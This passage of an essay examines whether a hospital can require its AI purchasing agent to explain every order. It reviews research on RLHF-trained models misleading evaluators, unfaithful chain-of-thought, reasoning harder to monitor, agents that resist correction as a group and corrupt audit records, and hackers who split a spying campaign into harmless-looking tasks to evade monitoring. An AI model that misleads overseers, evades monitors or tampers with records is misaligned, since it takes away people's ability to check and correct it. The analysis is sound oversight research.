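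The results suggest that the hospital could take an easy precaution by limiting how many claims an explanation may contain, so that she has time to check each one. But the AI system still matched some of the best debaters in the world when it was limited. A short explanation of the cooling pump is also more likely to leave out the maintenance contract.

### Training on people's approval

An agent might also learn to persuade without anyone telling it to. Developers usually train language models on people's approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model.

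*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the people who check the answers. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the story, each had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In another task, the model wrote a program and ten students had ten minutes to judge it. In training, the model was rewarded when its program passed two simple tests, because people who checked programs mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

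Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers. People also accepted far more of the wrong ones.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

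Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. This is roughly what one would expect from selection for persuasiveness, since contradictions are one of the few things that make readers suspicious.

For a while this looked like the best direct evidence for the objection. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* then reported serious faults in the code. The training software had cut the stories so short that the language model could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good, whether or not the answers were correct.

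Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups, the story questions with the general reward model. They restored the missing text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Training then raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign that it was gaming the reward. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, it learned little but still did not game the reward, so the faults were not the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation. They still accept that training on feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was a realistic part of their design.

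The experiment is now weak evidence about competent training and better evidence about a carelessly designed gate. A reward model that sees the argument but not the story is like a head of purchasing who reads the explanation but never opens the stock records, and the fix is to give her the records.

### How often stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can persuade her with true facts and still be unfaithful. For example, the agent might cite the pump's service log when the manufacturer's email had prompted the order. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes a model's answer, they check whether the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer.

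In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged an influential hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and the training method and model family mattered more than size. The average was 53.9% for hints that encouraged a model to agree with someone. Those hints are fairly similar to a supplier's email that calls a purchase urgent.

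The exact percentages should be read with some caution. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Answering multiple-choice questions with planted hints is also very different from purchasing. But the range is wide enough that the hospital could not assume either that its agent's reasons were real or that they were invented.

Where she looks for the reasons matters too. A keyword search in Young's data found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only about 28.6% of the answers they gave the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from the same set of questions in which the model had followed the hint, and found that the notes and the answer diverged in 55.4% of them. An explanation written for the head of purchasing is more like the answer than the notes, so she would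 learn more from the notes if she had time to read them.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that, in every model tested except GPT-4o, the step-by-step reasoning stayed almost the same when the model gave opposite answers to the same question on different occasions, and only the final attribution changed. If the purchasing agent behaves this way, much of its case for buying a pump would have supported not buying one equally well.

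Working notes may also become less informative. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for the new model GPT-6 Astra that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra misleads its ordinary users. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A newer, better-behaved model can therefore be harder to check by reading what it writes, and OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of auditing models that go beyond the chain of thought. According to Fortune (2026), several outside experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking its design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

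### A second system that argues against the order

As a remedy, Christiano has his consumer ask one expert for a recommendation, ask another to argue against it, and reward whichever persuades her.

This should work well against explanations that mislead by leaving things out. The case for the cooling pump is convincing until an opponent mentions the £4,500 of maintenance, which takes only one sentence. The head of purchasing can then check the order form for the contract. An opponent could also point out contradictions, which Kim and colleagues found make people less willing to accept wrong answers.

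*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* provides the most direct evidence. When participants saw both the merits and the demerits of an answer, a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong than in any other condition. When explanations gave only one side, that share was very high. This is encouraging, but reading a list of pros and cons differs from watching two systems compete for a reward.

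In a competition, selection makes the objections more persuasive as well as the explanations. If the opponent exposes the fault in 80% of the 64 bad orders that would otherwise get through, it stops 51 and leaves 13. But it also argues against the 9,405 good orders, and if it persuades the head of purchasing to reject 5% of them, the hospital loses 470 good orders. Using the opponent is then worthwhile only if a bad order costs more than about nine times as much as a lost good one.

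The remedy also works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. This seems likely when she can settle a dispute by checking a record. If the two systems disagree about which scanner company will still be in business in ten years, no record can settle it, and she may side with whichever system makes more claims. Two systems built on the same language model may also miss the same things.

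### An explanation writer with no stake in approval

The hospital could instead have the orders explained by a separate system that is not rewarded when an order goes through. MONA alone would not prevent misleading explanations, because it guards against multi-step hacks and an agent can write a misleading explanation in a single step.

Wen and colleagues have some evidence that the reward matters. They also trained models with a reward for correct answers, and those models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. But this changed the reward of the model that gave the answers and didn't test a separate explanation writer. Developers can reward correctness only where they can measure it.

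A separate writer that works from the agent's own account of the pump order will probably repeat the service log and leave out the email. If it works from the hospital's records instead, it can produce an honest justification but not a process explanation, since the records don't show what influenced the agent. A separate writer therefore suits the weak version of the rule better than the strict one.

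Selection for persuasive explanations can also return in other ways. If the hospital compares several explanation writers and keeps the one whose explanations get orders approved fastest, it is again selecting for persuasiveness. Even if the writer is not rewarded for making bad orders sound good, an agent rewarded for approvals can still choose what to propose. Out of fifty bad orders, it might learn to submit the one that looks best in an honest account.

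### Changing the stated reason

Some tests of an explanation give the same result however it is worded. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes one in which researchers change the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and see whether its choice changes as the reasoning implied. The engineer ran a test of this kind by rerunning the pump order without the service log. McCluskey, who has proposed a narrower form of the explanation rule, would also test explanations by varying the agent's inputs.

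Another kind of test alters the reasoning itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's chain of thought to see whether what follows depends on them, and reports that the effect varies with the difficulty of the task. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that merely disrupting the format of the reasoning changes a model's behaviour, so counting changed answers greatly exaggerates how much the content matters. After comparing the reasoning with neutral filler, it still found a dependence on the content, but a modest one. Before concluding that the content of the service log mattered, the hospital should check that the agent doesn't also drop the order when someone merely reformats the log.

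An omitted reason is harder to detect than an invented one. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes between stating reasons the model didn't use and omitting reasons it did. Suppose the agent needed both the log and the email before it would order the pump, but mentions only the log. Changing the log stops the order, so the explanation passes the test even though it leaves out the email. To find the email, the tester has to vary things the agent never mentioned. If the agent used a dozen documents to decide on an order, removing each in turn takes 12 reruns, and removing every pair takes another 66.

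A developer could also reward explanations for passing such tests, as *Position* suggests. That would give the agent a reason to describe itself accurately, at least in cases like those the developer tests. But more accurate explanations might not improve the orders. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between how faithful a model's reasoning is and whether its answer is correct.

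## Explained steps that add up to an unexplained whole

Suppose that every explanation the hospital's agent gives is faithful, and that the head of purchasing reads and understands all 10,000 of them in a year. She might still be unable to explain why the hospital now buys nearly everything from one company, or why it has overspent by £50,000. Understanding each order may therefore not be enough to satisfy the explanation rule, which also requires her to explain the orders' combined effect.

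### Why understanding the parts may not be enough

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that interpretability does not compose, meaning that people can build a system they don't understand out of parts they do. His example is a computer running a neural network. He knows how a transistor switches a current on and off, how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, how to write programs for that processor, and how to code and train a neural network. He understands every low-level part and how the parts connect, but doesn't really understand what goes on inside the trained network.

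Wentworth thinks the same is true of safety. A transistor has no goals, but if anyone can build an AI that pursues its own goals, they can build it out of transistors. An overseer could watch a single logic gate (a small circuit that combines a few signals) while a program runs and confirm that it does nothing suspicious, but this would do almost nothing to stop the program from causing harm. Wentworth admits that nobody proposes to oversee AI one transistor at a time. But people do propose giving thousands of researchers one small piece of a network each, or dividing a hard task into pieces that someone can check. He argues that the more pieces there are, the more of the difficulty lies in working out what they do together.

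Glove orders are much easier to combine than transistors, and the total cost of a year's orders is just their sum. But one order can change the case for another, and this is one way the hospital could come to depend on a single supplier. Suppose a supplier offers the hospital 1% off everything for each product it already buys from the company. The agent moves gloves there because they are slightly cheaper, then syringes, then bed linen. The price justifies each move, and each move increases the discount, so by the time the agent considers a twentieth product, the discount is 19% and hardly any other supplier can match it.

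People who replied to Wentworth didn't dispute the transistor example. One pointed out that people can choose to combine understandable parts in an understandable way, as they have in chip factories with billions of components and in the core of the Linux operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. On this view, the problem is mostly engineering, and the main worry is that an equally powerful system nobody understands might be much easier to build. Another reader doubted that people understand even these examples well enough to guarantee much about them.

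Large systems of this kind depend on clean interfaces. An interface is the boundary between two parts, and it is clean if each part depends on only a few agreed facts about the other. For example, a programmer can use a sorting routine without knowing how it sorts. One reply suggested that people could probably connect many well-behaved parts without the whole secretly working against them, if the interfaces were good and there were few odd interactions. It also suggested that optimists about dividing up an AI's work believe ordinary language is a good interface.

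Wentworth called this a good description of the disagreement, but said it had never occurred to him that anyone would think so well of ordinary language, since so much gets lost in it. He added that people seldom disagree about what counts as a tree. More often, someone, such as a client talking to a seller, can't express what they want. The hospital has this problem because it told the agent to keep the wards supplied at a reasonable price, but nobody thought to mention that it also wants a choice of suppliers.

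The hospital could still make the combined effect of its orders easier to work out. It could refuse any discount that depends on other orders, or require a separate decision before one company gets more than a quarter of its spending. But the agent would have to turn down the 19%, and these limits would cover only interactions that somebody thought of in advance.

### Parts that can work together

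Understanding every part of a model may not be enough, even if each part is simple. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict a model's rare, dangerous behaviour from its internal workings, argues that the parts must also be independent. Checking a network one neuron at a time wouldn't rule out deception, because a single neuron can't be deceptive and any deception would lie in how the neurons interact. He wants to break a model down into "pieces that can't conspire against you", each simple and none correlated with the others. He offers this as a working idea and doesn't define it precisely.

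The hospital's orders don't meet this condition, because they all come from one agent, and a habit that affects one order will probably affect many. Several agents may not meet it either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a group of agents has it whenever every member does, and proves that safety is not compositional. The proof uses two agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe as a pair. Overseers can avoid the problem by treating the group as one larger agent, but then they have to check the group as a whole and can't rely on checks of its members.

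*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result about agents' capabilities. Suppose one of the hospital's agents can add companies to the list of approved suppliers, and another can release payments to companies on the list. Neither can pay a company that doesn't exist on its own, but together they can. Hospitals already give these two jobs to different people for this reason, and rely on them not to cooperate. The proof needs only three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others. A map that links capabilities only in pairs can't represent the danger. The proof's example is deliberately minimal, so it doesn't show how often real combinations go wrong.

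At least one group has exploited this. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* how hackers used Anthropic's model Claude for a spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and then gave them to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch these tasks, and an overseer who asked for an explanation of each one could have got a good answer. Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can resist it as a group.

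Wentworth makes an exception for very capable agents. If each one wanted the group to behave well and could predict how its own actions would affect the group, the group probably would behave well. But the head of purchasing would then have to rely on the agents' understanding of the whole instead of her own.

### Two hundred explanations

Explanations can also be wrong, and over a long plan even rare errors add up. Suppose the agent is equipping a new operating theatre, which takes 200 orders, or about a week's purchasing. Each explanation has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 are right is

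$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

On average, two of the 200 are wrong, and the head of purchasing doesn't know which. To have a 90% chance that all are right, she would need each to be right about 99.95% of the time.

How much this matters depends on the plan. If the wrong explanation concerns the hand towels, the theatre can open anyway. But suppose the agent misreads the type of gas outlet in the walls and orders anaesthetic machines that don't fit. The hoses and valves it then chooses will also be wrong, although each is a sensible choice for those machines.

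Errors like these come in groups, so the 13% figure, which assumes they are independent, no longer holds. The chance that all 200 explanations are right could be as high as 99%, if they were all right or wrong together, or as low as zero, if every plan contained exactly two errors. The 99% figure for single explanations is almost useless for judging the plan unless somebody also knows how the errors are related.

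Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a design that would make such odds easier to calculate. An agent would run inside three layers of protection, and each layer would guarantee, with a stated probability, what the next layer assumes. The chain rule of probability then gives the chance that all three guarantees hold:

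$$P(A,B,C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A,B)$$

Suppose the hospital's stock records are right 99% of the time. When they are right, the agent stays within its authority 99% of the time, and when it also does that, the supplier accounts reject unapproved orders 99.9% of the time. All three guarantees hold about 97.9% of the time. Each probability is conditional on the earlier guarantees holding, so the calculation doesn't assume they are independent.

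This is a modern form of the reply about clean interfaces and has a similar weakness. The 97.9% figure covers only the three guarantees, none of which rules out a slow drift towards one supplier. Bensalem and colleagues sketch the design without claiming it is finished, and they leave extending it to several agents for later work.

### Losing £5 at a time

Even when every explanation is right, each order may do a little harm that nobody notices. Suppose the typical order costs £200 and the agent overpays by £5 on average. Prices also vary around the going rate for ordinary reasons, such as delivery charges and brief shortages, with a standard deviation of £100. An extra £5 is too small to notice amid that variation. If the variation follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of orders fall within £100 of the average, and about 52% cost more than the going rate, compared with 50% if the agent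 didn't overpay.

The average over many orders is much steadier than any single price, because high and low prices partly cancel. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of orders:

$$\frac{£100}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = £1$$

Over a year, the average overpayment of £5 is five standard errors above zero. Chance alone would produce an average that high about once in 3.5 million years of orders. The hospital has lost £50,000, even though the head of purchasing could have approved every order in good faith.

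If the same orders were spread over 100 small clinics using the same agent, each clinic would make 100 purchases and lose £500, an average of £5 per purchase. The standard error of that average is £10, twice the overpayment, so chance alone would produce an overpayment at least that large in about 31% of years. No clinic would have grounds for complaint, though together they would have lost the same £50,000.

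| Orders examined | Number | Total overpaid | Standard error of the average | Overpayment in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single order | 1 | £5 | £100 | 0.05 |
| One clinic, for a year | 100 | £500 | £10 | 0.5 |
| The hospital, for 40 working days | 1,600 | £8,000 | £2.50 | 2 |
| The hospital, for a year | 10,000 | £50,000 | £1 | 5 |
| All 100 clinics, for a year | 10,000 | £50,000 | £1 | 5 |

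A clinic on its own would need 16 years to reach the two standard errors that the hospital reaches in about two months.

The agent can cause this loss without a plan. In multi-step reward hacking, an early step sets up a later reward, whereas each of these orders does a small harm by itself. The loss grows because the agent's choices are biased in the same direction every time. Independent variations of £100 would mostly cancel, and over 10,000 orders they would typically leave the hospital only about £10,000 better or worse off.

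The calculation assumes that the ordinary variation is independent from one order to the next. A general rise in prices breaks this assumption because it affects many orders at once. If every pair of orders had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard error for the year would rise from £1 to about £10, and the hospital could detect the drift no better than a single clinic could.

### What to add up, and for how long

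To find such a drift, somebody has to audit the orders in aggregate, and the result depends heavily on the reference prices they use. If the hospital compares its prices with those of other hospitals that use the same agent, it will find no overpayment, because they all overpay by £5. It needs prices from buyers who don't use the agent, or its own prices from before the agent arrived, adjusted for inflation. Comparing orders from the same month would also remove much of the correlation that a general price rise causes.

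Auditors also have to choose which effects to measure. Checking prices wouldn't reveal that the hospital depends on one supplier, though adding up its spending by company would. Neither check would reveal that the gloves tear. Measuring everything would produce false alarms, because some results will look odd by chance. If auditors track 1,000 quantities and investigate any that are at least two standard errors too high, they will investigate about 23 false alarms in a year when nothing is wrong. Raising the threshold to five standard errors would remove nearly all of these, but auditors would then miss an average overpayment of £2, which costs £20,000 a year.

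Automatic detectors have the same limitation. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a controlled study of software that labels agents' behaviour, found that a label could be correct under the detector's own rule and still describe the agent's actions incompletely or misleadingly. The agents worked on artificial arithmetic and chemistry tasks, but the same thing could easily happen in purchasing. A detector that flags orders costing over £300 more than the going rate would flag about 16 of the hospital's orders in a year, compared with about 14 if there were no overpayment.

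Some effects won't be in the records. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that more records from the same system can't show what happens in situations the system never entered. It proposes adding tests designed to cover those situations. If the hospital has had no epidemic since it bought the agent, another 10,000 ordinary orders will reveal little about how the agent would buy during one. The hospital could test the agent in a simulated epidemic in which no order reaches a supplier.

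An audit must also cover enough time. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, call an effect diffuse if it is hard to observe in any single case and shows mainly across many. Their example is an agent that screens, interviews and hires a company's staff, then judges the performance of the people it hired. Bias in such agents could take years to notice, and its worst effects might appear only when somebody compares many companies.

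Chan and colleagues conclude that owners may have to keep an agent's records long after it stops running and join them to the records of the agent that takes over its work. So the hospital's audit shouldn't start over each time the developer updates the model. An update could still change the agent's behavior, so auditors should examine the periods before and after it both separately and together.

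### Who holds the pooled records

The 100 clinics can find their loss only by combining their records, and someone has to hold the combined set. The agent's developer often has it already, since whoever runs an agent can normally see what goes in and out. But the developer may be causing the overpayment, if it takes commission from suppliers. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could subtly benefit their developers, much as large online platforms favour their own products. Suppliers are an even worse choice, because a supplier that knew what every clinic paid could work out how much more to charge.

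A regulator might do better. Chan and colleagues point to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees American derivatives markets and collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can add up their dealings across accounts and brokers. Another possibility is a data trust, in which the owners or their representatives decide how others may use the records. This seems a better fit for 100 clinics that want to know about their agent without giving the government a permanent view of their business.

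Pooling records reduces privacy wherever they are kept. As Chan and colleagues observe, when an agent does much of a person's work, information about the agent is almost information about the person. Orders for gloves reveal little, but an order for a drug that treats one rare disease could reveal that a small clinic has a patient with it. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each party the least detail and the fewest records that its purpose requires. Totals are less intrusive than records with the names removed, which are less intrusive than full records.

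An auditor could find the overpayment from totals alone. Each clinic could report its number of orders, the sum of its overpayments and the sum of their squares, and the auditor can then calculate the pooled average and its standard error without seeing individual orders. But this works only for questions someone thought of before collecting the figures. If the auditor then wants to know whether one supplier accounts for the loss, the clinics have to hand over more detail, so the audits that protect privacy best are also the least able to find anything unexpected.

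### Whether the records can support an audit

All this assumes that the records are complete and accurate. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless it keeps evidence good enough to audit. That evidence must let an auditor establish what the agent did and in what context, whether it followed the rules, who or what was responsible, and whether anyone has altered the evidence.

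Nian and colleagues show that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the hospital's records have no field for quotes, an auditor can't tell whether the order for the cooling pump, or any other large order, followed the three-quote rule, however many orders the hospital logs. Records can also lack context. A record might show that the head of purchasing approved an order but leave out that she had refused it twice that morning.

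The evidence also has to survive tampering. In several incidents in 2026, agents with no approved way to coordinate improvised one. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports that they moved to corrupt records they controlled when someone else's check depended on those records. Nian and colleagues recommend linking each entry to the previous one with a cryptographic code, so that changing an entry breaks the chain, and signing the entries so that outsiders can verify them.

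Their evidence suggests that this is practical but uncommon. An automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. Security faults are only an indirect measure of auditability, but a project that lacks basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

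Nian and colleagues also report on a checkpoint that intercepts each action, checks it against the rules and writes a signed record before the action takes effect. It blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set, raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless actions, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Nobody at the hospital would notice that delay, but it covers only automatic checks. An order that needed approval from the head of purchasing would still have to wait for her.

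Reconstructing events without good records is much harder. One method hides statistical signals in agents' text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. When all the agents' identifiers were removed, its attributions were correct only about 22 to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives.

All three sets of results come from the researchers' own tools, and nobody has yet used them to audit a whole system from start to finish. The framework also checks each run of an agent separately, against rules that a machine can check. Each of the hospital's slightly overpriced orders complies with every rule, so the auditor would correctly find all 10,000 compliant and miss the £50,000. Good records are necessary for an aggregate audit, but someone still has to add them up. Nian and colleagues' open problems include how several parties could reach a joint verdict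 when each holds only part of the evidence.

### Auditing agents as a population

Some effects appear only when many owners' agents react to the same event. Suppose the purchasing agents at 100 hospitals learn that a glove factory has closed, and each orders 60,000 gloves instead of the 15,000 its hospital needs. Together they order 6 million instead of 1.5 million, and the suppliers run out. Each hospital could explain its order as a precaution against a shortage, and an audit would show a sensible purchase at a fair price. No single hospital's records would show that the agents caused much of the shortage.

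*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that most safety methods are "pointwise", meaning they govern how one copy of a model responds to one input. They can therefore succeed on every copy while the group does something nobody trained any of them to do. Chan and colleagues suggest directly monitoring signs of collective behaviour, such as prices that move together, which may mean agents are colluding.

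*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) tests a way of doing this in advance, called population auditing. The researchers observed how simulated groups of language-model agents influenced one another in normal conditions on a security triage task (deciding which possible threats need attention). From this they could forecast the group's average behaviour when attackers later tried to sway it, including in larger groups. That is encouraging, because testing each agent alone would miss this influence. But the result covers only one kind of task, and tests on three other families of models didn't produce enough variation to show whether the method works for them.

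Nobody could do this kind of auditing by hand. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that certifying an agent once is not enough, because its behaviour can change, and that explanations should cover the whole course of its actions as well as single decisions. Auditing at that scale may require AI, and the paper leaves open whether humans, simpler AI systems or other agents should do it. The ARC researcher's condition matters here, because an auditor built on the purchasing agent's own model would not be independent of it. Anderson recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model, preferably one from a different family.

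### Explaining what the audit finds

Finding the £50,000 doesn't explain it. Five standard errors make chance a very poor explanation, but there are many others. The agent may favour suppliers who call their products urgent, as it did with the pump. Suppliers may have noticed that it never haggles. Or it may be paying for faster delivery, which has kept the wards from running out. The hospital might then decide that the £50,000 was well spent, for a reason that no single order's explanation mentioned.

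Auditors can narrow this down by comparing groups of orders. Suppose the 5,000 orders that followed a supplier's email cost £10 too much on average, and the other 5,000 cost the going rate. The emails may have caused the overpayment, or they may only have coincided with it, since suppliers probably send more of them when stock is short and prices are high. To find out which, an engineer would have to rerun a sample of the orders without the emails, as she did for the pump.

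By then the agent has placed the orders. The gate could not have blocked the overpayment, because the agent never proposed it and each order contained at most a trace of it. The hospital can still apply the rule to future orders by stopping the suspect kind until someone can explain the drift. But stopping every order that follows a supplier's email would also stop replacements for deliveries the supplier had just postponed, and the wards could run out of gloves.

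## Useful actions the rule would block

Some of the actions that overseers can't explain are good ones, and the explanation rule blocks them along with the bad.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues against a general requirement for AI to be explainable, which many ethical guidelines, including Google's and Microsoft's, had called for. He takes its purpose to be letting a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's decision. He objects that the requirement should apply to decisions rather than to whoever makes them, that many uses of AI carry too little risk to need it, and that wherever people could use the explanations, they wouldn't need machine learning.

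### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. Children don't have to be able to explain everything they do, because the need for an explanation comes from the harm an action can cause. Refusing someone a loan therefore requires an explanation, whether a bank manager or a neural network makes the decision.

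This objection applies only partly to the explanation rule, because the rule already covers actions. But it covers every action an agent takes and exempts a human buyer who does the same thing. On Robbins's view, the hospital should decide which purchases need an explanation and then require one from whoever makes them. A human buyer would also have to explain the £4,000 cooling pump, and nobody would have to explain a box of printer toner.

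This seems right about how much harm a bad order can do, since that doesn't depend on who placed it. But who placed the order may affect how likely it is to be bad. The head of purchasing knows her buyers better than she knows the agent, so she has a reason to ask more of the agent than of them.

Robbins's examples of low-risk uses include software that flags suspicious card payments, where the customer makes the final decision, and an algorithm that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The algorithm recognised cardiac arrests with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and did so about 30 seconds sooner. A rule that required reasons would prevent call centres from using it, but Robbins argues that people should judge it on its accuracy, because the worst it can do is miss an arrest that the operator would have missed anyway.

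He concedes that operators might come to assume a caller is fine unless the algorithm reacts, and that it is very hard to show that an algorithm can't do harm. Each of the hospital's glove orders carries little risk, but small overpayments can add up, so the hospital can exempt small orders from explanation only if somebody still reviews them together.

### Recognising a bad reason

Robbins calls his last objection a catch-22. An explanation of a loan refusal helps only if someone at the bank can tell whether the reasons are acceptable. But if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, such as the applicant's debts and income, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

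This assumes that anyone who can recognise an acceptable reason could have listed all the acceptable reasons in advance. Robbins's own example, a system that refuses a loan partly because the applicant is short, suggests otherwise. A loan officer would see at once that this is a bad reason, even if she had never thought to put height on a list. The head of purchasing likewise noticed that nothing in the agent's explanation accounted for 60,000 gloves, without a rule about how many gloves are too many.

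Even a complete list of considerations wouldn't show how to weigh them. If 20 considerations can affect an order, and each is either present or absent, there are $2^{20}$, or just over a million, possible combinations. The head of purchasing could judge whichever one came up, but deciding them all in advance at one a minute would take her about ten working years. A formula could cover many combinations at once, but the simple reordering formula would have led to more glove orders from a supplier that had postponed its deliveries.

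*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary lab tasks. The team disagreed about how much of the method to put in the instructions. When the instructions were sparse, the agent had to supply the method itself and did slightly worse in one small test, but by writing full instructions the scientists risked solving the problem for it. Passi and Singh conclude that spelling out every important detail defeats the purpose of delegating. The scientists knew their methods well enough to judge the agent's work, yet still found it a burden to write everything down beforehand.

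Robbins's objection works better for printer toner, where a few fixed considerations decide the matter and a simple program is enough. He also discusses reasons that people can't recognise as good or bad. He imagines a diagnostic system that relies on the exact colour of a patient's eyes. A doctor couldn't tell whether this was a good reason until somebody tested it. Robbins says that if it passed, doctors could add eye colour to an ordinary program. They could, but only because machine learning had found the connection. Until the test was finished, the explanation rule would block a diagnosis that might be correct.

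### Judgement that is hard to put into words

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Limits to Legibility* that demanding reasons can make judgement worse. He divides the reasoning of AlphaGo, the Go program, into two parts. One is a search through possible moves, which a person can read as a series of board positions. The other is a neural network's estimate of how promising each position is, which draws on a huge number of past games and can't easily be traced to particular ones. Kulveit thinks human experts work in a similar way, and that a Go grandmaster would play much worse if he had to choose the moves he could justify best.

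He also thinks people often reach a conclusion by one process and justify it by another. In his example, someone doubts that a productivity system would help an acquaintance. Asked why, the doubter cites studies he read about on Twitter, then gives in when the other person points out that the studies are weak. His doubt actually came from meeting about a hundred similar people, and the argument never addressed that experience.

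The same thing could happen at the hospital's gate. Suppose the agent passes over the cheapest gloves because it learned in training to respond to a pattern in suppliers' behaviour that often precedes late deliveries. Its written explanation mentions only a delivery charge. The head of purchasing finds that the charge doesn't apply, so the agent switches to the cheapest supplier, and the gloves arrive late. As with the cooling pump, the reason she refuted had not produced the order, but this time refuting it removed a good influence instead of leaving a bad one in place.

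Kulveit would rather people admit that a judgement comes from a process they can't explain, and describe the experience behind it and how often the process has been right. The agent's developer could tell the hospital that the agent had learned from two million medical orders, and that its unexplained warnings about suppliers had been correct in 180 of 200 cases. This would not be a justification of the particular order, so it would fail even the weak version of the rule.

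Kulveit still expects society to benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning. His evidence consists of examples, and Go is again an unusually easy case because players find out who won. If a buyer has bad intuitions about ten-year contracts, the mistakes may not be noticed until after the buyer has retired.

### When an unexplained action is worth the risk

Let $p$ be the chance that an unexplained action is good, $g$ the gain if it is good, and $L$ the loss if it is bad, with both measured against doing nothing. On average, allowing the action is worth $pg-(1-p)L$. This is more than zero only if

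$$p > \frac{L}{g+L}$$

If an order could gain the hospital £10,000 or lose it £1 million, the chance that the order is good must exceed 99%. If the gain and the loss are equal, the chance need only exceed 50%. The formula counts a pound lost the same as a pound gained, so a hospital that a £1 million loss would bankrupt should require a higher chance. The explanation rule blocks an unexplained order however likely it is to be good.

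Supporters of the rule can reply that nobody knows $p$ without an explanation, but a track record can provide an estimate. Suppose the agent has placed a series of similar orders and all of them were good. The table shows how many the hospital would need before it could say, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a good order is above the bar.

| Gain if good | Loss if bad | Chance needed | Good orders in a row needed |
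|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £10,000 | 50% | 5 |
| £10,000 | £90,000 | 90% | 29 |
| £10,000 | £1 million | 99% | about 300 |
| £1,000 | £1 million | 99.9% | about 3,000 |

The hospital will soon have 300 glove orders by which to judge the agent, but it will never sign 300 ten-year scanner contracts. It therefore has the shortest track record for the decisions that need the most evidence. A track record is also useful only if the hospital can see how the orders turned out and the agent hasn't changed much since placing them.

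Robbins doubts that a record can justify a decision at all. If the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient, it would be absurd to defend this by pointing out how good she is. The example is convincing because everyone knows that surgeons shouldn't leave sponges in patients, and that outweighs her record. A strange order is also evidence of a mistake, though weaker. Suppose 99% of the agent's 10,000 orders are good, but the head of purchasing can't explain 100 of them, and 30 of those are bad. An unexplained order then has only a 70% chance of being good.

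The hospital therefore needs a record of unexplained orders in particular, but the rule blocks them all, so it can't get one. It could ask the agent to write down the orders it would have placed and check later how the prices changed, but this wouldn't show whether the gloves would have torn. To find that out, the hospital would have to place some of the cheaper unexplained orders as an experiment.

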